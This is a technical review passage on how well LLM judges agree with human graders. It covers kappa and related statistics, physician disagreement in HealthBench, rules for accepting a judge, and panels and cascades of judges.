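*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found a similar spread. It tested LLM judges on seven criteria for grading chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini.

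Pooling can also inflate measured agreement between people. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five researchers rate an AI assistant's answers on four qualities. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three qualities, so the four averaged at most 0.36. Pooling the ratings for all four gave 0.54. Granqvist and colleagues explain that differences between the qualities add to the pooled figure, and recommend interpreting agreement with a judge one quality at a time.

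A separate kappa for each criterion is harder to calculate when each prompt has its own rubric, because a single reply provides only one label per criterion. Researchers can collect many replies to the same prompt and measure agreement within each criterion. If that costs too much, they can at least run the judge on the criteria without showing it the replies. Any pooled agreement it then reaches comes from guessing which criteria people usually mark as met.

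### Graded scores and the offset

For graded scores, quadratic-weighted kappa compares the average squared difference between the human score *h* and the judge's score *j* on the same answer with the average when each human score is paired with every judge score:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - j_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_k (h_i - j_k)^2}$$

Weighted kappa can be low even when two raters' scores are perfectly correlated. In Lyu and Thompson's example, a worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the judge scores each one four points lower, so the correlation is 1.0. The average squared difference between their scores is 16 when both scores are for the same summary and 20 across all 25 pairings of a worker score with a judge score. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 16/20 = 0.20.

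The judge's four-point offset doesn't affect correlation, which depends only on how scores vary around their own averages. Adding four points to each of the judge's scores raises weighted kappa to 1 but leaves the correlation unchanged. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant wouldn't change the correlation either. Correlation is enough for a developer who only needs to rank answers, but it can't show whether a judge's 7 means the same as a person's 7.

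Weighted kappa can also be lower than rank correlation when both graders are people, because it is affected by differences in severity and in how much of the scale they use. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), two examiners marked the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. Their rank correlation was 0.55 and their weighted kappa was 0.38, which suggests that they differed in at least one of these ways as well as in their rankings. Both figures are rough because the sample was so small.

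Weighting also requires levels that run from worse to better. In Granqvist and colleagues' study, one of the qualities graded was whether the assistant kept to its intended scope, with the levels "below target", "on target" and "above target". The outer two are opposite kinds of failure, so it makes little sense to treat them as the furthest apart in quality. The researchers point this out and treat their results for that quality as the least reliable.

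Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea more generally. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled together. Researchers can choose a measure of disagreement that suits categories, ordered levels or numbers. Alpha also allows more than two graders and missing labels, so it is convenient when each person marks only some of the answers. It still has the prevalence problem. In the first example, alpha is 0.80 for citing a source and 0.12 for avoiding insults, almost the same as kappa.

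### Raw agreement and repeatability in 21 judges

Results are hard to compare across studies that use different statistics. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed tests of judges against human experts and found a median raw agreement of 0.83 in 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 in 10. If labels were split evenly between met and not met, raw agreement of 0.83 would give a kappa of only 0.66. The two medians must come from different kinds of tasks or from judges of different quality, so neither can be used to estimate the other.

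*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both statistics for the same judges. The study collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. The judges compared pairs of answers instead of marking criteria, but the statistics work the same way. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, including ties, and JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct labels.

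| Judge | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: raw agreement | JudgeBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.964 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.664 | 0.283 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.645 | 0.289 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Chance agreement can explain only a small part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, not the reported 0.51. The more likely cause is that their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them, so much of the gap would come from judges and people disagreeing about ties. Subtracting 34 to 41 points from raw agreement in other studies would therefore be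 a mistake.

The results show that a judge's agreement on one benchmark poorly predicts its agreement on another. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench kappas ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, so small differences changed the ranking there, while the JudgeBench kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875.

The third benchmark, RewardBench, is an extreme case of the prevalence problem. Its standard setup for this kind of test always puts the better answer first, so the correct label never varies. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and every judge gets a kappa of 0, however accurate it is. When Norman and colleagues randomized the order, kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

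They also measured how consistently each judge repeated its own verdicts. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 between repeated runs on MT-Bench. Yet when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench comparisons. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.977 and 3.5%, so a judge can be both consistent and fairly insensitive to order.

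High repeatability is partly due to the settings. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model output its most likely next word each time, so most repeated verdicts should match. The judge that always returns "met" for complete sentences and "not met" for diagrams would have perfect repeatability.

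## How much agreement is possible when the experts disagree?

Two physicians often label the same reply differently on the same criterion, and when they do, no judge can match both. Researchers therefore compare a judge's agreement with human graders to the graders' agreement with each other on the same items. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to grade chatbots' replies to health questions, includes a large public test of this kind.

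### The HealthBench grader check

Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria for one conversation each, but 34 criteria, including one on emergency referrals, apply to many conversations. Two to five physicians marked whether a reply met one of these shared criteria. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader by comparing its verdicts with the physicians' labels, and GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709.

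The check compares the judge with each physician's label instead of a majority vote. Suppose physicians A and B mark a criterion as met and C marks it as not met. A judge that marks it as met has two matches and one mismatch. The check scores each physician against the others in the same way, so A matches B but not C. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a pipeline for building medical language models, reran the check and found a macro-F1 of 0.672 for the physicians and 0.698 for another judge, Gemma-4-31B.

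By this measure, both judges agree with physicians slightly better than physicians agree with each other, but the two judges can still score the same model differently. On the shared criteria, Gemma gave gpt-oss-120b a score 6.4 points below the one OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. The check also leaves out criteria that apply to only one conversation, which made up 85% of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI Overviews of medical topics.

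### What the labels show about disagreement

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the check's 60,896 labels, given by 186 physicians to 29,511 cases. A case is one reply marked on one criterion. The physicians chose "met" for 77.0% of labels and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They therefore agreed on 77.5% of cases, barely above the 77.0% of labels that a judge would match by always answering "met". For two graders with these rates, kappa is about 0.36.

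To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted this model:

$$\text{label} = \mu + \text{physician} + \text{criterion} + \text{residual}$$

Here *μ* is the average label, the physician term measures how lenient each physician is, and the criterion term measures how often replies meet each criterion. Physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, criteria for 15.8%, and the residual for 81.8%. Differences in leniency therefore explain little of the variance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

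The residual, however, includes more than disagreement. The model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also includes differences between good and bad replies that every physician would recognise. The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate the two. A pair of labels has a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match, so the average variance within a case is 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.1125. The total variance is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177, so 63.5% of it is within cases and 36.5% is between them. Subtracting the physicians' share from the first figure and the criteria's share from the second splits the residual into about 61 percentage points of disagreement and 21 points of agreed differences between replies.

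The kappa of 0.36 also overstates agreement, because it pools all the criteria. The same figures imply an average kappa of only about 0.25 within a single criterion.

The 61 points could reflect lasting disagreements between physicians about particular replies, or individual physicians who would answer differently on another day. The data can't distinguish these explanations because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding in breast tissue, only 53% of the time, so physicians' inconsistency with themselves could account for a large part of the 61 points.

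They also looked for features that predict disagreement. Medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and a numerical representation of the whole text helped little or not at all. They conclude that much of the limit on agreement is structural. But with about two labels per case, even a perfect predictor would seem weak, because two physicians will still agree half the time on a case that divides physicians evenly. At a disagreement rate of 22.5%, knowing exactly how divided physicians are on every case could explain at most 35% of the variance in whether two labels differ. A feature that explains 3% is still weak, but 35% is the right maximum to compare it with.

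### Borderline replies and missing context

Physicians disagreed most about replies of middling quality. The disagreement rate was 38.5% for replies that earned "met" less than half the time, and 1.9% for those that earned it more than 94% of the time. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same labels determine both quality and disagreement, and a reply with nearly all "met" labels can't have much disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas estimated quality without the case in question, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation.

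The type of uncertainty in the prompt gives a more useful clue. Physicians had separately classified the prompts behind 8,526 of the cases:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. If a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's age, for example, one physician may want the reply to ask for it while another accepts general advice, but when the medical evidence is unsettled, both may agree that the reply should mention the uncertainty. The three groups may also have had different criteria, which could account for some of the gap. Clearer prompts would probably reduce disagreement, but they wouldn't remove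 most of it, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation.

### Human-human agreement is not a ceiling

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement among physicians mechanically limits GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709. The limit is real, but it can be well above human-human agreement, because a judge can learn to give the answer that most physicians would give. Two invented extremes, both matching HealthBench's rates of disagreement and "met" labels, show how much the limit depends on the way disagreement is distributed.

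| | Concentrated disagreement | Evenly spread disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| How physicians divide | 50–50 on 45% of cases, unanimous on the rest | 87–13 on every case |
| Two physicians agree | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Best possible judge agrees with a physician | 77.5% | 87% |
| Best possible macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The best judge can only guess on the evenly divided cases in the first extreme, but it can always side with the 87% in the second. Two labels per case aren't enough to show which extreme is closer to the truth. GPT-4.1 scores below the best possible macro-F1 in both, so disagreement among the experts probably doesn't explain all of its errors.

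### Comparing judges and physicians on equal terms

Comparisons with human-human agreement often favour the judge, because the judge is compared with the majority label and each human with one other person. Suppose three physicians and a judge each give the correct label 80% of the time, with independent errors and equal numbers of met and unmet criteria. Two physicians then agree 68% of the time. The judge agrees with the majority of the three 74% of the time, because a majority is right more often than one person. A physician agrees with that same majority 84% of the time, because it includes the physician's own vote. Although all four are equally accurate, the judge's 74% looks better than the physicians when compared with 68% and worse when compared with 84%.

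*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medical practice. Two physicians marked a reply to each conversation, and a review group settled their disagreements. The judges included the recent models GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Compared | With | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judge setups | Settled labels | 0.795–0.851 |
| One physician | The other physician | 0.756 |
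| Each physician | Settled labels | 0.858 and 0.898 |

Hisada and colleagues point out that every judge scored higher against the settled labels than the physicians did against each other. But both physicians scored higher than every judge against those same labels. Neither comparison shows whether the judges or the physicians are more accurate, and the second favours the physicians because their own labels became the settled ones wherever they agreed.

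A small test on the original English labels is fairer because it compares both judges and physicians with individual physicians. On 852 labels from 52 of the conversations, judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians scored 0.728. *MeditronFO* found the opposite on the full set. The smaller sample or the particular judges may explain the difference.

The macro-F1 scores for the Japanese labels and HealthBench's English labels aren't comparable. The Japanese physicians agreed on 75.6% of labels, slightly less than HealthBench's 77.5%, but their macro-F1 was 0.756, higher than HealthBench's 0.672. This is mainly because 48% of the Japanese labels were "met", compared with 77% in HealthBench, and macro-F1 falls when one label is rare.

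### Rules for accepting a judge

Several research groups have turned human-human agreement into a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had three people rate 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with a reference answer. They required a judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human scores, then calculated

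$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here *κ* is the judge's average kappa with the three people, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. A judge counts as human-like if *z* is between −1 and 1. Of the 54 judges, 23 met both conditions, and four more had a *z* above 1, which Han and colleagues call "super-consistent". The average kappa between people was 0.801.

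Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is a very rough estimate, and grading more answers doesn't add pairs. The rule also gets easier to pass as the pairs' kappas spread out. If the kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with 0.785 fails, with a *z* of −1.8. If they are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, which have the same average, a judge with 0.68 passes.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, accept a judge if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of individual physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, marked 1,296 criteria for replies about laboratory reports and scored 0.930 against the majority of three physicians. Each physician scored between 0.883 and 0.918 against the other two, and a fourth physician decided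 when those two disagreed.

This comparison is fairer than most because the judge and the physicians are both compared with a consensus of other people. In the example with 80% accuracy, both would agree with that consensus 74% of the time. The judge here passes comfortably, but the second condition is easier to meet with a small sample. A judge that scored 0.80 with an interval from 0.68 to 0.92 would pass, since the interval includes the physicians' average of 0.904. Collecting more labels could narrow the interval and make the same judge fail.

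The standard is also lower on difficult criteria. On criteria about applying medical evidence to the patient, the physicians averaged 0.801 and the judge scored 0.848. Zhao and colleagues caution that the judge's higher score doesn't show that it is better, because the physicians' own labels were least consistent on these criteria.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge would be a better choice than recruiting another person. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and counts how often the judge matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the person left out. It also counts how often that person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the person if

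$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

and the difference is statistically significant. The two *ρ* values are the shares of answers from those counts, and *ε* is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set *ε* at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

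The size of the allowance, *ε*, can decide whether the judge beats an expert. Suppose that, over 200 answers, the judge matches the other annotators better than an expert does on 20, worse on 40 and equally well on 140. Ties count for both, so *ρ* is 0.80 for the judge and 0.90 for the expert. The judge beats the expert with an *ε* of 0.2, even though it did worse twice as often as it did better, but not with an *ε* of 0.1.

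High disagreement among experts can make the test harder to pass, but it can also make it much too easy. Calderon and colleagues say it makes the test harder because the comparison is less certain, which can be true when the sample or the allowance *ε* is small. But if three experts and a judge all choose between met and not met by flipping coins, the judge and the expert left out will do equally well on average. With 100 answers and an *ε* of 0.2, the judge will almost always pass.

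The test requires the same people to label all the answers, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each answer, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the judge passes if any increase in disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, is reliably below 10%. Alpha can therefore fall by up to 0.01 if it starts at 0.90, and by up to 0.08 if it starts at 0.20.

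Noisy labels also make this test more lenient. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also require at least three labels per answer, which rules out the 94.1% of HealthBench cases that have exactly two.

### Agreement and correctness

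None of these rules tests whether the human graders are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, such as met and not met, a judge that always copies the majority vote gets the best possible score on their test. If most physicians follow an outdated guideline, a judge that follows the new one will lose points for its correct verdicts.

The images in one of Omar and colleagues' datasets have known labels, so the test's results can be compared directly with accuracy. Human annotators were 94% accurate on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging for tasks where people are usually right, but it is little evidence of how the test performs on a criterion where experts share a mistake.

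The criterion itself can also be wrong. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that awarded ten points for "incorrectly" stating that a herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, although that statement would be correct. A judge and a physician could agree perfectly on whether responses meet this criterion and still reward the wrong thing.

A pass also applies only to the tasks and people tested. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians on 91% of emergency-room scores, while physicians agreed with each other on 88%. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, it agreed with them on at most 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' level. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared judges with two groups of Chinese physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly more senior. A strict GPT-5.1 judge had a macro-F1 of 0.779 with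 one group and 0.738 with the other.

### Keeping the majority or the spread

Developers also have to decide what to do with conflicting labels before they train or test a judge. A majority vote gives one clear target and removes many careless errors, but it hides how close the vote was. Suppose 60% of physicians would label a criterion "met" for each of 100 borderline replies. With enough physicians voting, the majority label would be "met" for all 100, although the average physician would give that label to only 60. With three physicians per reply, the majority label would be "not met" for about 35 of them, purely because of which physicians happened to vote.

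Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full distribution of labels, so that a benchmark can distinguish an error from agreement with a minority of physicians. This requires more graders per case than HealthBench has, because a 1–1 split has no majority and could come from a population divided 50–50 or 90–10. On a fixed budget, collecting more labels per reply also means labeling fewer replies.

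A judge that predicts the majority well can still fail to represent the minority. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, judges that followed the larger of two groups usually passed the test, but judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. They suggest running the test separately for each group if each group's view matters. They also offer a stricter version in which a judge fails if it raises agreement too much, because that would hide real differences between people. LLM-Rubric also preserves these differences by making predictions for individual graders.

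The best way to combine graders' labels depends on why the graders disagree. If they differ on whether a reply lists five hikes, someone has probably miscounted, and a majority vote is sensible. If physicians differ on whether a reply is cautious enough about chest pain, they may have different tolerances for risk. A reward model can then learn from the share of physicians who passed the reply, such as 0.6, instead of treating the criterion as met.

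## Can agreement among judges stand in for human labels?

Several LLM judges can mark the same answers for far less than experts would charge. In one experiment described below, five judges scored about 1,400 texts under six versions of the rubrics for a total of $237. A developer may want to treat the judges' verdict as correct when they agree. If they disagree on a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and the developer could fix it without asking an expert.

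The case for a panel of judges depends on the judges making different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 70% of the time.

### Nine judges, about two independent votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where a real panel falls between these extremes. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The errors of two judges had an average correlation *φ̄* of 0.391. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *k* correlated ones is

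$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

The nine judges on this panel are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. More elaborate voting methods closed at most 11% of that gap, even when they could use the correct labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time.

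The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best judge requires human labels, which the panel was supposed to replace. The average judge scored only 67.5% on the first dataset, so a developer without labels would still gain 4.5 points by using the panel. Kohli similarly attributes an earlier, more favourable result by Verga and colleagues (2024) to their comparing panels with the average judge.

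Many of these judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the task didn't involve a rubric. The studies below used newer judges and written criteria.

### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether judges' disagreements can be used to repair a rubric. They split the rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and had five judges mark a development sample. From each rubric, they selected the criteria on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, taking at most half of the rubric's criteria and no more than five. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote each selected criterion after reading the disputed answers and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it also received examples that all five judges had passed or failed. The process used no human labels.

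Almost any added example or explanation might make judges agree more, so Han and Kim also made a control version of each rubric, in which the same model rewrote an equal number of other criteria. They preregistered their hypotheses and tests in a dated file, not a public registry, before running the evaluation or extracting its human labels.

The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows how much agreement changed after the rewriting. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. A rank correlation measures their agreement with people on summaries and chatbot replies, and macro-F1 measures it on health replies.

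| Dataset | Among judges | Among judges, compared with control | With people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Health replies (HealthBench) | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chatbot replies (USR) | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On summaries, the judges clearly agreed more with each other, and the control shows that the choice of criteria mattered. Disagreement can therefore help developers find criteria that judges read differently. Agreement with experts didn't detectably change, although the interval includes both a small gain and a small loss. The drop on health replies wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

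The other two datasets are weaker tests of the method. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the test items, and none of them had examples attached. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities.

A version of the hiking rubric shows how agreement can rise without any benefit. Suppose a criterion asks for "brief paragraphs", and a reply's paragraphs have 70 words each. Three judges set the limit at 50 words and fail the reply, while two set it at 100 and pass it. The editor then sets the limit at 50, and all five judges fail the reply. The share of judge pairs that agree rises from 40% to 100%. If the human graders had 100 words in mind, the share of judges that match them falls from 40% to zero.

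Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and using a small set of human labels or the graders' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. Judges can also agree on an obvious misreading. In a preliminary check, one criterion required a reply *not* to ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply broke this rule but still marked the criterion as met, and GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict.

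### Do judges and people agree about the same thing?

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compares agreement among judges, among people, and between the two. Five judges and three people scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of numbers give the average correlation between pairs of graders.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person, corrected for noise |
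|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |
| Natural, grammatical language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |

On the last two criteria, judges agree with each other about as much as people do, but the correlation between a judge and a person is only 58% to 66% as high as between two people. The figure is 88% for task quality, which had requirements graders could verify.

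Noise alone can't explain these gaps. If all the graders measured the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be about √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.36 for language, not 0.207. Dividing the actual correlation by this value gives the last column, a standard estimate of how closely what the judges have in common matches what the people have in common:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{\text{judge–person}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{judge–judge}}\; r_{\text{person–person}}}}$$

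Averaging judges' scores reduces their individual noise but not the errors they share. The study reports the effect of averaging as angles between sets of scores, which are converted to correlations here. On the language criterion, one judge has a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people. The average of five judges reaches 0.38, and an unlimited number of similar judges would reach a projected 0.40. A third person reaches 0.43. The study emphasizes that no panel of these judges would match a person on this criterion, but five judges close most of the gap between one judge and a person. On task quality, two judges are enough to do better than one person.

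The study also tested whether training could make judges score more like people, using medical advice in three Indian languages. Fine-tuning three open models on 5,683 human ratings increased the spread of their scores from 32% to 107% of the human spread, on average, but their correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. A developer who compared only the distributions of scores would greatly overestimate how well the training had worked.

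Rescaling didn't help much either. One fine-tuned judge's scores had a correlation of 0.136 with human scores before rescaling, 0.112 after a linear correction fitted to 40 human-scored answers, and 0.144 when the correction was fitted to 160. The same model without fine-tuning reached 0.184 when its prompt included up to three human-rated examples per criterion. All these correlations are low, perhaps partly because the human labels are noisy. The released ratings don't identify individual raters, so nobody can check how well the raters agreed.

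### Different kinds of judge, similar errors

Judges with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) with Jev, the commercial model that scored well against RubriX on human labels. Jev is a decision model, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. In October, they added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

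They compared both with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine test sets with human labels. Two of the sets had met/not-met criteria, and seven had mostly ordered levels. For five of the sets, the table shows how often each judge's label exactly matched the human label. The last column shows the accuracy of a baseline that does not use the answer.

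| Test set | Jev | Decider | LLM judges | Without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (met/not met) | 81.0% | 80.3% | 76.1–79.2% | – |
| Health replies (met/not met) | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4–79.6% | – |
| Essays by learners of English | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1–29.8% | – |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2–54.6% | 60.0% |
| Explanations for laypeople (LFQA) | 68.7% | 69.5% | 65.0–71.6% | 68.1% |

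Across all nine sets, Jev was significantly better than an LLM judge in four of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in four. In eight others, the two were reliably within five points of each other, and the remaining 11 were inconclusive. The Decider was better in eight and worse in five. Jev marked everything in 29 seconds for about six cents, while the LLM judges took from 14 minutes to nearly two hours and cost between $1.80 and $20. Decision models are therefore an attractive replacement for cheap LLM judges.

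Some of these accuracies are no better than those of simple baselines. On HelpSteer2, always choosing the most common level for each attribute gives 60.0%, more than Jev or any of the LLM judges. The Decider scored slightly but not significantly higher than this baseline, and its training data included HelpSteer2 labels. On LFQA, the baseline uses only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer, and no judge's accuracy differed significantly from it. Both baselines were fitted to the test labels, which gave them an advantage. The judges also had a higher weighted kappa than the LFQA baseline, at 0.43 to 0.51 compared with 0.28, so they seem to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

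On all seven test sets with ordered levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges in the comparison with Jev and 0.31 between a judge and the labels. Noisy labels could produce this pattern even if the judges made independent errors, so Rao and Callison-Burch also examined the errors.

The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets, 84 in total, and checked whether each of the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer. The LLM judges did so in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. To estimate the rate expected if errors were independent, the researchers measured how often each LLM judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. That rate was 50.3%. For the Decider, the corresponding rates were 86.5% and 47.9%. Jev's result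 hardly changed when the LLM judges read whole rubrics at once, reasoned for longer, or were replaced by more expensive models from the same companies.

The 96.0% applies only to Jev's most confident errors. The LLM judges repeated 58.5% of all Jev's errors on HelpSteer2, compared with an expected 26.9%. Shared training data could be one cause. For instance, the Decider's released training code uses a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label synthetic examples.

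### When every judge disagrees with the label

Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. One answer in LFQA said that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of the three raters called the answer entirely accurate, while Jev and all the LLM judges called it partially accurate, and Gemini pointed out the false claim. When several judges agree on a verdict that differs from the label, that can be a good reason to check the label.

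In other cases, the raters seem to have used a standard that the criterion didn't state. The essays came from students in grades 8 to 12 who were learning English, and the raters had trained on that kind of writing. Jev and the LLM judges scored them about half a level to one level too low. Adding one level to every score raised their accuracy to between 46.8% and 59.6%, while the two raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. The researchers chose this correction using the same essays, so the gain is somewhat overstated. The Decider did well without the correction, for unclear reasons.

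The criterion on whether a chatbot's reply is engaging allows a cleaner comparison because its wording was identical in two test sets. The three LLM judges and Jev scored replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters in one set, but at most 0.31 levels below in the other. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters judged each reply relative to the others in its set. If so, judges given only one reply can agree perfectly with each other and still miss the raters' standard, so comparing the judges' verdicts won't reveal the problem.

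### Passing uncertain cases to a second judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge marks every item, and the items it marks with low confidence go to a more expensive judge. Suppose the cheap judge keeps 600 of 1,000 items. On 20 of those 600, the cheap judge is right and the expensive judge would be wrong. On another 15, the cheap judge is wrong and the expensive judge would be right. The cascade then gets five more items right than the expensive judge would alone, a gain of 0.5 percentage points. If the two judges make the same mistakes, a cascade can add little to the expensive judge's accuracy.

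Rao and Callison-Burch used the verdicts they had collected to calculate what such cascades would have achieved. When they set the confidence threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the best cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by 1.5 points, but the cascade did worse on six of the nine test sets. Even with the threshold chosen on the test data, no cascade with cheap LLM judges gained more than 2.7 points in any of their settings. Taking the median verdict of several judges never significantly improved on the most accurate judge.

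Cascades were much better at saving money. On most test sets, a cascade could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost. On health replies, a cascade starting with Jev cost about 16% as much as Gemini alone.

### Keeping only the criteria on which judges agree

*CalibratedRubric* offers some evidence in favour of using agreement among judges. Instead of rewriting disputed criteria, it removes them. It scores each criterion by how often all the judges agree:

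$$\hat q = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

If the judges all agree on nine of ten answers for a criterion, its score is 10/12, or 0.83. If they all agree on only eight, the score is 0.75. At the strictest threshold, 0.80, the method keeps the first criterion and drops the second. The method needs at least three judges to be informative.

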